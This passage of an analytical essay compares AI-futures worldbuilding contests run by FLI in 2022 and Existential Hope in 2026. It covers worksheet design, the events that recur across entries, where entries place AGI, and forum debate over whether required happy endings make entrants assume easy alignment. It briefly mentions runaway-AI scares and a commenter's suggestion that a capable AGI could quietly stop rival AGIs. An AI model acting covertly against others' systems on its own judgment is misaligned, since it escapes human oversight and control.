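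Neither team dealt fully with resistance. Burden named the losers from centralisation but didn't say what most of them would get in return for giving way, and he expected some people to go on wanting independence after 2045. Vassar's office workers resist successfully, which is more believable than a world where everyone accepts losing their job. But his schools stand empty and employers can no longer use a candidate's educational history, and he doesn't say how teachers or universities responded. Nor does he explain who made the hiring rule in a country whose politicians have largely stopped making laws.

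The interviews contain no yearly statistics, so readers can't use them to check whether the teams' data points follow from their events. Vassar mentioned one figure for 2045, a Chinese life expectancy of "well over 100 years". It was about 78 in 2022, so it would have to rise by about a year every year for 23 years, even though the best doctors in this world are still human and the only AI capable of original science works on music and a few approved books.

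## A 2026 contest that asks for three dates

In 2026 Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute, built a contest called the AI Futures Challenge around its worldbuilding course. In the course worksheet, participants give events for only three years: 2030, 2033 and 2035. The worksheet also has a question about weaknesses. FLI's 2022 contest had no such question, and Mako Yass published his doubts in a separate appendix.

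Foresight, a non-profit founded in 1987, supports powerful new technologies and tries to steer them towards good uses. It made the course with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, and Anthony Aguirre gives one of the guest lectures. According to FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, the course aims to teach worldbuilding and backcasting to people who then design their own version of 2035.

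Existential Hope announced the contest on 12 May 2026, according to its newsletter *Archive*, seven weeks before the 30 June deadline. *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (2026) offered the money to "young people" and welcomed students and beginners. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter, alone or in a team, after taking the free 90-minute course. The best world would win $5,000. Five other prizes, of $1,000 each, would go to the best visuals, the best transformative technology, the best transformed sector, the best institution and the most inspiring vision. Existential Hope's own team was to pick the winners by mid-July.

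### A world where AI is still a tool

Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet* describes the starting conditions. In 2035, AI is powerful, but people still direct it. AI speeds up progress in healthcare, energy, materials science and space. But automation has badly disrupted knowledge work, policies such as a universal basic income haven't kept pace, and access to AI's benefits is unfair.

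These conditions remove the hardest part of FLI's contest, the arrival of AGI and the years after it. Entrants in 2026 don't need to include AGI, so nobody in their worlds has to control a machine more capable than people. They can also assume that AI remains a tool until 2035, which would otherwise need explaining because several large companies are trying to build AGI.

The troubles are set in 2035, the same year as the hopeful vision, so an entrant has to explain both how the good parts came about and why governments, despite years of warning, failed to help people who lost their jobs. No question in the worksheet covers that failure. Some entrants may instead treat the troubles as problems their world has solved by 2035. Existential Hope allows for this, because it calls the conditions "constraints" and also tells people to make the frame their own.

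### The worksheet, question by question

The worksheet has 30 items in five assignments. Entrants begin with something that gives them hope and turn it into a one-line vision. Then they choose a technology and answer six questions about it: which challenge it helps to solve, one way it changes life by 2035, how AI makes it more effective, whether that AI is "Tool AI" or "Replacement AI", who drives its development, and what new norms or unintended consequences emerge. The question about who drives development is useful because entrants could follow FLI's example of an event, "X invented", without naming an inventor. After that, entrants list three to five values and describe one way of governing that upholds at least two of them.

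In the fourth assignment, backcasting, entrants summarise their 2035 world in two or three sentences and then answer three questions: what happened in 2030 to move toward that vision, what happened in 2033, and what marked success in 2035. FLI's rule would require 20 events and ten statistics for 2026 to 2035. Existential Hope asks for three answers and no statistics, and only the answers for 2030 and 2033 describe events leading to the 2035 world.

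Backcasting normally means working backwards from a goal, choosing each step because a later one needs it. Someone who wants a clinic in every village by 2035 might work out that 5,000 nurses must finish training by 2033, and that the colleges to train them must open by 2030. The worksheet also starts with the end, but then goes to 2030 and moves forwards. Entrants can choose the events for 2030 and 2033 separately, because each event only has to help the vision in some way and no question links the two.

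The timeline also omits its first four years, 2026 to 2029. The only question about the time before 2030 comes later and is about an action somebody could take today to help the vision become real. It's a good question, and Wagner's essay would have benefited from addressing it more, but entrants don't have to explain how that action would lead to the 2030 event.

In the assignment's other questions, entrants name one obstacle or ethical tension and describe alternative paths their world could have taken. They finish with a short self-critique, identifying a part of the plan that might be too idealistic and suggesting how to make it more realistic.

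The table shows two ways to answer, both invented, for a world in which nurses in Kenyan villages use AI to diagnose illness.

| Question | Answers that only list | Answers that explain |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | AI diagnosis becomes cheap | After a trial in which nurses with AI catch as many cases of pneumonia as doctors do, one county lets nurses prescribe antibiotics |
| 2033 | Every village has a nurse | Parliament extends the county's scheme after the doctors' union wins paid reviews of difficult cases and drops its lawsuit |
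| 2035 | Children are healthier | Child deaths from pneumonia in the first county are 30% below their 2030 level |
| Obstacle | Some people don't trust AI | Doctors lose income when nurses prescribe |
| Alternative path | Progress is slower | A nurse's fatal mistake in 2031 ends the trial |
| Action today | Raise awareness | Pay for a trial in one county's clinics |
| Self-critique | The technology may take longer | The union settles too easily, so the deal may need a second attempt |

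Both sets of answers complete the same worksheet. The answers on the right pass all four checks: they state causes, they can't be reordered, the doctors resist until they get something in return, and the statistic follows from the events. The answers on the left fail almost all of them.

The obstacle question is the most likely to help because it prompts entrants to think about who might oppose the plan. But they only have to name an obstacle. They could write that doctors will lose income and still put "every village has a nurse" under 2033, without explaining why the doctors gave in. They could also avoid opponents altogether by choosing an ethical tension, such as privacy. FLI's contest had much the same split, with dates in the timeline and reasons in the answers to prompts. A better question would be "Who opposed the event of 2033, and what changed their minds?"

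Entrants can use the question about alternative paths to describe branches that a timeline leaves out, such as the one in which Yass's leaders do nothing. Even a one-sentence answer requires an entrant to find a point where events could have gone differently, which usually means knowing why they happened as they did.

Self-critique is less reliable in a contest with prize money, because an entrant who hopes to win $5,000 has a reason to confess to something harmless. Yass's appendix was much franker, but no prize was at stake.

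### What entrants send to the judges

The worksheet is coursework, and entrants submit their worlds through a separate form. The rules in *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, an unofficial copy of the contest's website, describe this form only as open-ended questions with space to upload media. The form may well follow the worksheet's fifth assignment, a final summary of the world. The summary's eleven items include a vision, two technologies, an institution, a transformed sector and an optional image or video, which closely match the five smaller prizes.

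The final summary has no place for 2030 or 2033, nor for alternative paths or an action today. If the form follows the summary, the three dates stay in the entrant's own copy, where the judges never see them. They could still help entrants think, but an entrant short of time could skip them without being marked down. Existential Hope wrote this version of the worksheet before the contest, so it may have changed the questions since.

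Two items in the final summary do relate to how the world came about. Entrants have to describe a major crisis that the world has overcome and explain how it was solved, which the obstacle question doesn't require. They don't have to say when the crisis happened or what caused it. They also critique their world a second time, by saying which part might be too easy and what barrier could challenge it.

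The copied site also lists the judging criteria, which are imagination, "ambition grounded in reality", coherence and hopefulness. Existential Hope's own announcement confirms the deadline and prizes but doesn't cover judging. A world meets the ambition criterion if it aims for something big but stays close enough to the present "that you could trace a path there". This comes closer to asking entrants to explain the transition from the present than anything in FLI's published 2022 standards.

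The demand is still fairly weak. A solar-powered world would meet the standard if a judge who knows a lot about energy policy could trace a path to it, even if its author never thought of that path. Coherence doesn't make up for this, because it concerns whether technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together in 2035, which they could do in a world that was impossible to reach by then. None of the six prizes is for the best path.

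### The gallery, and why it can't settle the question

While the contest was open, Existential Hope's online gallery had ten pages of worlds by people who had taken the course. The first page showed eight worlds, one of which was labeled in its title as a test of the submission process. *elteerkers's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also invited more experienced thinkers to contribute plausible and strategically relevant futures to the gallery.

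Two of the worlds on the first page begin after big technology companies have lost their dominance. In "The Dawn of the Living Council", centralised corporate technology networks have failed by 2035 and open-source AI has replaced them. In "The Open Horizon Network", the world has moved "completely" away from profit-driven digital monopolies. Neither opening line gives a cause or a statistic, or mentions any resistance from the companies, which are some of the richest in history. The opening line of "The Dawn of the Living Council" also does not make clear whether open-source AI brought the corporate networks down or filled the gap after they failed.

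It would be unfair to mark the full entries down for this, because their opening lines look like vision statements, and nobody asked entrants to put a history there. The line for the world "Equilibrium" starts "To redefine the future of healthcare", as the worksheet's template for a vision suggests. The lines do show how large some of the changes are. A complete move away from digital monopolies within nine years would need a lot of explanation, and two dated events leave little room for it.

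The winning entries would be better evidence, but even they couldn't show whether fewer dates and direct questions about obstacles produce better-connected accounts, because the two contests' entrants were too different. FLI's contest was open for three and a half months and attracted teams of professional researchers such as Core Central's. Existential Hope's was aimed at young people and asked them to take a 90-minute course and fill in a form. Its entrants also had an easier history to write, because it covered a shorter period and involved no AGI.

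AI assistance also makes the comparison harder. FLI's contest closed seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the 2026 rules allow AI tools and don't require entrants to say how much they used them. A chatbot can link seven unconnected milestones with "because" and "as a result" within seconds. If the 2026 entries stated more causes, a reader couldn't tell whether the questions had made entrants think harder or a chatbot had supplied the connections. A proper test would give similar people the same rules on AI and randomly assign them either a yearly timeline or three dates with questions about obstacles.

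### What other contests ask about the path

Before the 2026 contest, the Foresight Institute ran a challenge for worlds set in 2045, the same year as FLI's. Foresight explained in *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, its episode notes on the winners, that a detailed scenario should lead people to ask "What actionable steps can we take now" to bring it about. An author can answer that question well without knowing what happens in 2035, because it is about the first step.

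Cities of Orare won the challenge. In its world, AI-powered prediction markets called Orare improve democracy, policy and the distribution of wealth. Countries across Africa and elsewhere adopt them, which leads to more decentralised government and then to gains in health and the economy. Foresight's summary gives a clear chain of effects but doesn't explain why any government adopted the markets. Jackson Wagner's entry, which also relied on prediction markets, had trouble explaining this too.

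Rising Choir came second. Foresight Institute describes its world as having a communication system that draws more people into democratic decisions, abundant energy from better solar panels and batteries, and a humanoid robot in every household. Each of these could happen without the others. FloraTech, in third place, depends on a network of AI agents with limited powers and strong ethical constraints, which Existential Hope calls the backbone of its global society. An author with that idea would need to explain why everyone who builds AI agents accepts the limits.

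Foresight's next contest requires much less. Existential Hope is offering $10,000 for the best meme, short video or other brief piece about a realistic, hopeful future. Entries are due by 1 November 2026. The judges will consider whether the vision is possible, but entrants don't have to describe a path or give any dates.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also moved away from dated timelines. In October 2022 it invited screenwriters to submit pilot scripts set in a positive future. Its later contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, sought work that would teach new audiences about the risks of AI far more capable than people. It accepted any format, including video games and installations, and a required timeline would have made little sense for work this varied. FLI had planned to give $50,000 to five winners, but the judges liked Suzy Shepherd's video "Writing Doom" so much that it added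 a grand prize of $20,000.

FLI's 2025 contest came closer to asking for a path, though the rules didn't require a dated history. FLI ran it to publicise an essay by Aguirre, and Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* gives the rules. In 2022 Aguirre had wanted hopeful worlds that contained AGI, but the new campaign's message was that people should "close the gates" on it. Entrants could submit anything that took no more than 20 minutes to read, watch or play, and had to rate their use of AI from 0 to 10.

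FLI mentioned a possible special prize of $2,500 for a positive vision of the future that "explains how we got there", but it left the choice of special prizes to the judges, so entrants couldn't count on this one. A 3,000-word story about someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish, which FLI suggested to entrants, would have suited the prize well. The narrator could skip uneventful years and spend a thousand words on the year in which the opponents gave way.

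## Which events recur and where entries place AGI

FLI gave every entrant in 2022 the same ground rules, prompts and yearly timeline, so their worlds were bound to resemble each other. For example, every complete entry has a new social institution because one prompt required it. Events that several entrants added without a prompt are better evidence of what they expected.

### The entries and the table

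The comparison covers eleven entries and a draft. Eight of the entries won first, second or third prize, and the Future of Life Institute devoted a podcast episode to each. Four of these are Yass's To Light, Wagner's Peace Through Prophecy, Core Central and Hall of Mirrors. The other four winners are:

- Crossing Points, by Namgyal, Hanschke and three others
- Digital Nations, by three people who were living in Kenya
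- AI for the People, by the writer Chi Rainer Bornfree, the Occupy Wall Street co-creator Micah White and the illustrator J.R. Harris
- Computing Counsel, by a machine-learning expert, a mechanical engineer and a biological anthropologist

The remaining three entries are by David Wood, The Millennium Project and the HARMONIC AGI Team. The Millennium Project's entry won a fourth-place prize, and the HARMONIC AGI Team put its answers to seven of the prompts online. The draft consists of another entrant's planning notes.

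The comparison covers only Wood's timeline in full. For the other entries, it relies on prompt answers, interviews and summaries, so their timelines may contain other events.

The Millennium Project (2022) reported about 500 registrations and 144 finished entries. More than two thirds of those who registered did not finish, perhaps partly because of the 72-item timeline, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about their reasons. The Future of Life Institute's contest page gives the number of teams, people and countries but doesn't describe what the 144 worlds contain, and general searches turned up no published analysis of them. Eleven entries, most of them prize-winners, can't represent the whole field. The judges were looking for plausible and hopeful worlds, and their favourites may be more alike than the rest.

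| Entry | Year of AGI | Safety agreement or agency | Warning accident | Income or wealth reform | Longevity advance | Climate turning point | New way of governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Wood | By 2036 | D90 rules, 2034 | Riots over fake news, 2023 | Basic income trial, 2024 | Rejuvenation in wide use, 2038 | "Victory", 2035 | League of democracies, 2023 |
| Peace Through Prophecy | | Delhi Accords, 2040 | Flash Crash War, 2038 | Cap on inequality, 2040 | | | Futarchy |
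| To Light | | AWSAI | | Equal shares in future resources | Brightmoss | | |
| Core Central | 2040 | Preservation and Alignment Organisation | Runaway AI scares | | Anti-ageing drugs | | Cores help run governments, by 2043 |
| Hall of Mirrors | | | | State loans support most people | Chinese life expectancy over 100 | | |
| Crossing Points | | UN consortium | | Wider basic income | | | AGI predicts policy outcomes |
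| Digital Nations | | | | | | | Nations without territory |
| AI for the People | | | | Income from personal data | | | Lawmakers chosen by lot |
| Computing Counsel | | | | Companies share out rivals' wealth | | | |
| HARMONIC AGI Team | 2039 | Oversight councils | | Worker-owned companies, from 2028 | | | Online library of voting methods, 2020s |
| The Millennium Project | | | | | | | |
| Another entrant's draft | Late 2026 | | | | | | |
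| **Count, without the draft** | **3** | **6** | **3** | **8** | **4** | **1** | **7** |

A blank cell means the event does not appear in the sources, though it may still happen in that world. Wood fills every column partly because all 48 of his events are public. The row for The Millennium Project is empty because its announcements describe the team and the parts of the entry but no events. The counts are therefore minimums, and comparing two columns is safer than comparing two rows.

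### What the form produced

The columns with the highest counts match FLI's prompts on wealth, governance and AGI safety. Another prompt covered life expectancy, so the longevity advances in entries are less surprising. FLI did not ask about a warning accident or the climate, and those columns have the lowest counts apart from the year of AGI.

Eight entries include a wealth reform, mostly because FLI's prompts asked about wealth. Entrants were free to choose their answers, and their reforms differ widely. Wood and the Crossing Points team both rely on a universal basic income. In other entries, people sell their personal data, own a share of humanity's future or join a co-operative. If entrants had shared a theory of how AI's wealth would spread, more of them would probably have picked the same mechanism.

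Entries had to cover inequality, and in the HARMONIC AGI Team's entry, 70% of countries have a Gini coefficient below 0.4 in 2045. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The team attributes this result to worker ownership, better schools and new economic systems. But on World Bank figures, roughly that share of countries was already below 0.4 in the early 2020s, so the statistic doesn't show that any of these reforms worked.

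Entries gave equally varied answers to the prompt about avoiding arms races and wars. In Crossing Points, an AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes to reduce tension between countries. It foresees that countries could fight over control of it, so it creates a virtual war in which they compete for shares that let them influence how it is updated. Elaine Czech, a team member, told the Future of Life Institute that this sounded to her like betting on sports, and she agreed with the host's comparison to the board game Risk.

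The HARMONIC AGI Team proposes the "Jedi Force Framework", in which anonymous engineers develop the ability to disable other people's weapons. Diplomats and secret infiltrators check the information the framework relies on.

Both ideas answer FLI's question, but neither team explains why a government would accept them. A country that loses the virtual war still has its real army, and one that expects to lose has a reason not to take part. Most governments would treat the Jedi engineers, an anonymous group that could switch off their missiles, as an enemy.

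### What entrants added themselves

People who refuse the new technology appear in at least four entries, although no prompt asked for them. Wood's entry has "naturality advocates", and Yass's has screenless retreats. In Computing Counsel, some people become addicted to AI art tailored to their exact tastes, while others boycott media technologies altogether. The refusers in Crossing Points call themselves HUmen, for "heavily unplugged men". The most extreme of them live off the grid in tiny homes and sometimes commit terrorism.

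Entrants evidently expected some people to reject AI, but usually made them a small minority who live apart or protest briefly, and so never have to be won over. In none of the four entries does a majority of voters reject AI. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, the host asked the Peace Through Prophecy team what would happen if citizens used their new democratic powers to shut AI down. Holly Oatley, who wrote the entry's stories, replied that AI would have to earn people's trust by showing results. That is a reasonable hope, but an author could also have written a 2034 referendum in which voters reject AI.

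Another common theme is life in smaller communities that people choose for themselves. Peace Through Prophecy has "affinity cities", where people with the same interests or values settle together. The HARMONIC AGI Team has "neo-villages", whose members help raise each other's children. In Digital Nations, people belong to states that don't depend on geography. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Computing Counsel describes social networks that become smaller and more intimate as the technology improves. Even the media bubbles in Hall of Mirrors help sustain the people in them.

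FLI's ground rules describe a world of great powers, but five of the eleven entries imagine people organising their lives around much smaller communities. FLI's question about how people find fulfilment may have led some entrants to this idea, as may the two years of lockdowns and video calls before they wrote in early 2022. Core Central instead moves towards a single world state, though it too has small AI systems for local communities.

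The podcast host raised a good problem with affinity cities. A child might grow up in a town devoted to surfing and hate the water. Unlike the first residents, the child didn't choose the town, and may have family reasons to stay. Oatley agreed that there could be clashes. A timeline that runs to 2045 is long enough for such a child to grow up and leave, which would have made a better event for the 2040s than another invention.

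Six entries include a safety agreement or agency, and in four of them a frightening event comes first and gives people a reason to act. The event is an accident or conflict in Wood's, Wagner's and Core Central's entries, and a test result that kills no one in Yass's. FLI had asked only how the world kept AGI safe, so these four entrants could have described governments that acted on expert advice, but they seem to have thought that argument alone wouldn't be enough.

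Crossing Points applies the same idea to food. An outbreak of cattle disease in the 2030s speeds up the move to plant-based and lab-grown meat, including a popular mixture of chicken and bacon. Czech didn't expect many people to change their minds about animals, so in the entry they change what they eat because of the disease and the new products. The outbreak is a believable cause, but an accident is also convenient for an author, who can give it any date and doesn't have to explain anyone's decision to bring it about.

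### Where AGI arrives

Only three of the eleven entries give a year for AGI. AGI has arrived by 2036 in Wood's entry, and it arrives in 2039 in the HARMONIC AGI Team's and in 2040 in Core Central's. The ground rules allowed any year up to 2040, so all three fall within the last five of the 19 years available. The planning notes place AGI earlier, with an assumed public announcement in late 2026.

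The four AGI dates don't mark quite the same event. Wood dates AGI to when the last major sceptic gives in, and the planning notes use a public announcement. The HARMONIC AGI Team uses the year one system clears "the final hurdle". Core Central's date is only counted back from 2045. These dates could fall years apart in the same world if a company kept its AGI secret for two years or sceptics held out for five.

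A late date for AGI makes the timeline easier to write. An author who chooses 2026 has to set 38 events in a world with AGI, compared with ten for 2040. FLI offered no reward for choosing an earlier, harder date.

Authors also have to leave time in their timelines for whatever makes AGI safe. In the HARMONIC AGI Team's history, councils and committees spend almost 15 years examining the technology before it becomes AGI. If AGI had arrived in 2026, they would have had about two years. In Wagner's story, governments need more than a decade of reform before they can handle the Flash Crash War. In such stories, the author may choose the date of AGI only after working out how long the preparations take.

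The dates also can't be read as forecasts because the rules required AGI by 2040. Somebody who expected it in 2060 had to move it forward, and their entry could then give the same date as one from somebody who did expect it in 2040. Wood also moved his date forward. If all 144 timelines were collected, their AGI dates would probably cluster just before the limit, and the rule alone could explain that.

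### The years before and after

Wood's timeline on dw2 has exactly two events for every year, so its events can cluster by subject but not by number per year. AI is involved in 14 of the 48 events, counting a fusion reactor that it helps to design. Eight of those 14 fall within three years of 2036 (2033 to 2039). AI features in 57% of the events in those seven years and 18% of the events in the other 17 years.

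So Wood's timeline has more AI events in the years around AGI, though three of the eight are tests or prizes, such as the Oscar-winning film. After 2039, AI appears only in 2042, when it proves that time travel is possible, and in 2045, when it decodes messages from other civilisations, and neither event affects how people live.

Entrants who could pick their own dates, as they could in the prompt answers, mostly skipped the years after AGI. The HARMONIC AGI Team's seven answers mention 2022, 2026, 2028, 2033, 2035, 2039 and 2045, along with vaguer periods such as the mid-2030s. They contain no date between AGI's arrival and the final year, and none in the three years before it. Wagner's essay places the Flash Crash War in 2038 and the Delhi Accords in 2040, then gives no date until 2045. Core Central covers more of the period after AGI. Governments adopt its AGI over the three years after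 it arrives, then prepare to vote on a merger.

This is some evidence that the yearly rule had an effect. Without it, these authors tended to treat the arrival of AGI, or the agreement to control it, as the end of the history. FLI's rule required Wood to write something for 2041 and 2044, but he wrote about flying cars and family holidays on the Moon. Requiring a number of events can fill the years that authors would rather skip, but it can't ensure that they write about the people and institutions that have to adapt.

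### Reversals, losers and companies

Reforms in these worlds rarely fail. In Wood's entry, a promise to prevent cyber wars breaks down after four years, and some of the rival algorithms in the HARMONIC AGI Team's entry are dead ends. In the team's entry, new voting methods also spread through the Americas, India and then Europe and Russia, but China, Japan and Korea are still largely resisting them in 2045. These countries suffer no penalty for this, which is unusual in a contest entry and makes the reform more believable. None of the accounts includes a country that adopts a new form of government, regrets it and goes back.

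Crossing Points has the clearest reversal. AI first lowers the value of creative work by turning out predictable films and music. Later, people want handmade things again, and demand recovers for what the team calls "slow creative labor." Tracking tools also help people get credit for small contributions. Czech had studied traditional mask-making in Japan, and in her interview with the Future of Life Institute she cited Japanese efforts to preserve crafts and the earlier arts and crafts movement as precedents for the recovery.

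The same entry gives more attention than most to the people who lose out. Household robots can cook, clean and harvest plants in the attic, which makes manual labour less valuable and leads to a "manual labor revolution" and a wider basic income. The team admitted that it had no economist and wanted one to check whether the income scheme could work. The HUmen have a legitimate complaint, because buying goods and using a passport both require people to give up data, and would-be immigrants without data face discrimination. Other people take up the issue, and a public argument about consent follows, but the interview describes no resulting change in the law.

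Companies are in the background throughout these worlds, but few events depend on what a company decides. Computing Counsel is the best exception. Advertisers try to reach people, people use technology to filter out the advertisements, and the advertisers respond. The conflict escalates until it ends the internet as we know it. Each move gives the other side a reason for the next, which fixes the order of events without an outside disaster. Companies in this world also try to take wealth from their competitors and give it to their own customers. The Future of Life Institute doesn't explain how, but the motive is clear enough, since doing this would probably attract more customers.

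In a smaller example from Crossing Points, SkillJump begins as a system for training a company's employees. When the company goes bankrupt, an activist collective takes over the system and turns it into a personal tutor for everyone. The bankruptcy explains how an expensive product became public without its owner choosing to give it away. Most entries would have had a government provide the tutor.

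### Climate harm and safe machines

Wagner, a competitor himself, wrote a guide to his favourite finalists. He enjoyed Hall of Mirrors for what he called its pessimism, and also its realism, about people's motives and "the inadequacy of society's leading institutions". He described another entry, evidently AI for the People, as an "activist/leftist" utopia and praised its four-page comic. His choices suggest that the finalists' politics differed widely.

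The entries have more in common on climate change, which causes serious trouble in at least three of them. Wood describes deadly storms in 2025, and the HARMONIC AGI Team describes huge numbers of refugees in the 2020s and 2030s. Digital Nations, according to the Future of Life Institute, starts from the position of low-income countries that climate change has already affected. Yet only Wood includes a turning point. The Future of Life Institute introduced its podcast by describing the worlds of 2045 as having averted climate disaster, but its ground rules had only excluded global catastrophes in general. Without a prompt about the climate, an entrant could follow that rule without mentioning emissions.

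In the HARMONIC AGI Team's world, governments jointly run the "Kum-Ba-Yah Project", which uses AI to match refugees with communities, somewhat like a dating app. It compares their values and tracks housing, jobs and natural resources. Each community also gets an assessment of the difficulties and advantages of taking people in, with suggestions for avoiding strain on the local economy. Matching addresses the real objection that refugees strain the places that take them in, because a town with empty houses and too few workers may be glad of newcomers. It doesn't help with the hardest part of the problem, which is people whom no community wants.

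Entrants disagreed about how hard alignment would be. In Wagner's world it is still unsolved in 2045, in Vassar's the only AGI is kept in quarantine, and Yass published his doubts. Others made AGI safe, or at least manageable, by the kind of AGI they imagined. In Digital Nations, AGIs are "digital people" with minds modelled on the human brain and no wish to improve themselves without limit. In Crossing Points, AGI is so expensive that only governments and large organisations have it.

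The HARMONIC AGI Team's AGI grows out of Unity Logic, a candidate for a "master algorithm", a single method that could learn anything from data. Unity Logic improves as more people take part in it. The team writes that Unity Logic's focus on "harmonics" steers humanity away from dangers such as the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but doesn't define harmonics precisely enough for an engineer to implement them. The team also mentions years of lively debate about the system's goals but doesn't say what anyone discovered or changed as a result.

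An author who makes AGI safe by design has much less to put in a timeline, because there is no need to have a laboratory stop work in 2033 or a government give something up in 2037. Unity Logic's one decisive event is its introduction in 2022, the year the entrants were writing.

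## Whether a required good ending decides the middle years

Several entrants made AGI safe by imagining a kind that was never very dangerous. Commenters on the Future of Life Institute's Effective Altruism Forum announcement had worried about this before the entries came in. They argued over whether the ground rules described a possible world, and whether entrants required to reach a happy 2045 would assume good luck.

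### Five years of AGI in a recognisable world

One commenter objected to the rules that AGI must have existed for at least five years and that AI must be changing one sector after another. The commenter expected AGI to lead within a couple of years to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. At about the same time, the commenter expected a technological singularity, a change so fast and complete that nobody can foresee the world after it. On that view, no story could be plausible and also follow the rules. Others thought AGI would upset the balance between the United States, the EU and China even without a singularity.

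Anthony Aguirre, who described himself as partly responsible for these rules, replied that FLI varied one thing at a time because it wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". He also argued that superintelligence need not bring a singularity and that a rapid takeoff wasn't guaranteed. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site he co-founded, gave about a 20% probability to a takeoff lasting more than 60 months, which implies about 80% for a shorter one.

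A commenter called Rohin, evidently the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, used arithmetic to show that a slow takeoff fits the rules. Under the definition he used, the world economy doubles over eight years before it doubles in two. That first doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, which he called roughly double the current rate. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by at least the two years of the faster one. The singularity is then more than six years away, so an author could set a story five years after AGI and end it before the singularity.

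The world in that story might still be hard to recognise. If the two-year doubling starts as soon as the slow one ends, the economy is growing by about 41% a year in the fifth year after AGI. Shah's reply therefore makes the five-year rule easier to defend than the steady balance of power. Czynski, the contest's harshest critic in the comments, similarly wrote that even an eight-year doubling would seriously disrupt relations between countries. Czynski also thought such a slow takeoff unlikely, because an AGI able to improve itself would do so within months.

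Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic, found a way to fit a fast takeoff into the rules. In his version, AGI has already invented nearly everything, but people have asked it to release new technology slowly so that they can adjust. The AGI leaves many decisions to Washington, Brussels and Beijing because people still want those governments to matter. Czynski objected to a similar proposal, arguing that a group using its AGI so modestly would give a second or third group time to build one and use it without restraint. Someone else replied that a capable AGI could quietly stop the others.

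FLI's rules therefore limit how fast the world visibly changes, but not how fast AI improves. An author who imagines a very powerful and very patient AGI has to explain how people came to control it and what happened to their rivals. That explanation would take up much of the timeline's middle years.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo, whom the interviewer Jasmine Sun later introduced as a former OpenAI governance researcher, worried about what entrants would assume to reach a hopeful ending, though he did not object to hopeful endings themselves. Whether the future goes well depends partly on things people can hardly influence, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, and whether a frightening but survivable accident comes first. He feared that entrants would assume what was convenient about these things rather than what was probable. FLI hoped to draw policies from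 the entries, so it might then adopt policies that suit an easier world than ours.

He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid-19. They would write about a virus that spreads slowly and kills few people, masks and vaccines that work better than real ones, and a public that complies with lockdowns. A government that planned from these stories might impose a lockdown strict enough to damage the economy but too weak to control the real virus.

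Invented numbers show how this happens even if every author is honest. Suppose alignment has a 20% chance of being easy. A good ending follows in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. In 100 possible worlds, the results are:

| Alignment | Worlds | Good endings |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 |
| Hard | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 32 |

Alignment is easy in 16 of the 32 worlds that end well, so its probability among good endings is 0.5 instead of 0.2. An author who picked one of those 32 worlds at random would write about easy alignment half the time without cheating. A policy that works only when alignment is easy would appear to work in half the stories but have a one in five chance of working in the real world.

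The distortion grows with the number of conditions. Suppose the speed of takeoff and the timing of a warning accident have the same odds as alignment, all three are independent, and a good ending requires each of them to turn out well. The chance that all three are easy is 0.8% in general but 12.5% among good endings. Entrants also don't pick worlds at random, and a busy entrant might choose easy conditions every time because they take less explaining.

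### Realistic conditions and difficult actions

Kokotajlo's remedy was to start from realistic conditions and describe actions that lead from them to a good outcome. He didn't mind if the actions were very hard to carry out, since people can still work towards something difficult. He cared less about warning entrants of the problem than about warning anyone who planned to act on the results.

In the example, this would direct authors to the 80 hard worlds, of which 16 end well. Some of those 16 are merely lucky in other ways, but in the rest the good ending depended on something people did, and FLI could learn the most from those.

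The remedy is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which conditions are realistic. The commenters disagreed about whether takeoff would last months or years, and Aguirre thought it would be very difficult to assign accurate probabilities to the possible scenarios. FLI could have avoided choosing by drawing each team's conditions at random. If the draw had given easy alignment a 20% chance, about 29 of the 144 teams would have had to assume that alignment was easy and 115 that it was hard.

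Conditions are also hard to separate from actions. In January 2020, a story in which people received effective vaccines before the end of the year would have looked like wishful thinking. It happened partly because of luck and earlier research, but also because governments ordered doses before the trials had finished. Similarly, a slow takeoff might be a lucky fact about the technology or the result of a treaty that limits supercomputers. "2041: AI progress remains slow" could describe either, so the author needs to give the reason.

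### Whether an unlikely story can still set a goal

Aguirre agreed that outcomes achieved through people's choices were more interesting than lucky ones, though he expected any good outcome to depend partly on luck. In its note of 21 January, however, FLI didn't ask entrants to make alignment or takeoff realistically difficult.

The fullest defence of the contest apparently came from Jackson Wagner, who later returned to the thread to report his own entry. He argued that if AGI had a 70% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of ending well, writing about the 30% would be perfectly reasonable. If the chance of a good ending were 0.001%, a story about it might mislead people about what was likely, as a tale of a bloodless communist revolution followed by permanent prosperity would. He would think better of even that tale if its author worked out the most peaceful realistic route. In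 his view, FLI had chosen a goal that almost everyone could accept, and the entrants' job was to find out whether any plausible path led there.

Czynski replied to another defender that a positive vision "is a lie" if it is false. This is too strong, since FLI had told entrants they weren't making predictions. A country can usefully aim to eliminate malaria by 2035 even if it will probably fail. But its health ministry can't act on a story in which the mosquitoes die out by themselves. Wagner's argument justifies an unlikely ending, but not unlikely conditions that nobody can bring about.

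He largely accepted Kokotajlo's objection, calling it fair, and predicted that entrants would skip over alignment by saying it had turned out to be surprisingly easy. He suggested that FLI balance the contest with another about how everything could go wrong.

### What the entrants assumed

The entries mostly match Kokotajlo's prediction. For eight of them, the table shows both a fact that helps the world survive and something people do.

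| Entry | Favourable fact | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| David Wood | AGI becomes vastly more intelligent and stays benign | 90 democracies enforce safety rules |
| Peace Through Prophecy | The warning war is small and comes in time | The superpowers merge their AI laboratories |
| To Light | Researchers can read an AGI's real expectations | They show world leaders the danger |
| Core Central | Frightening accidents come well before AGI | Funders pay for more alignment research |
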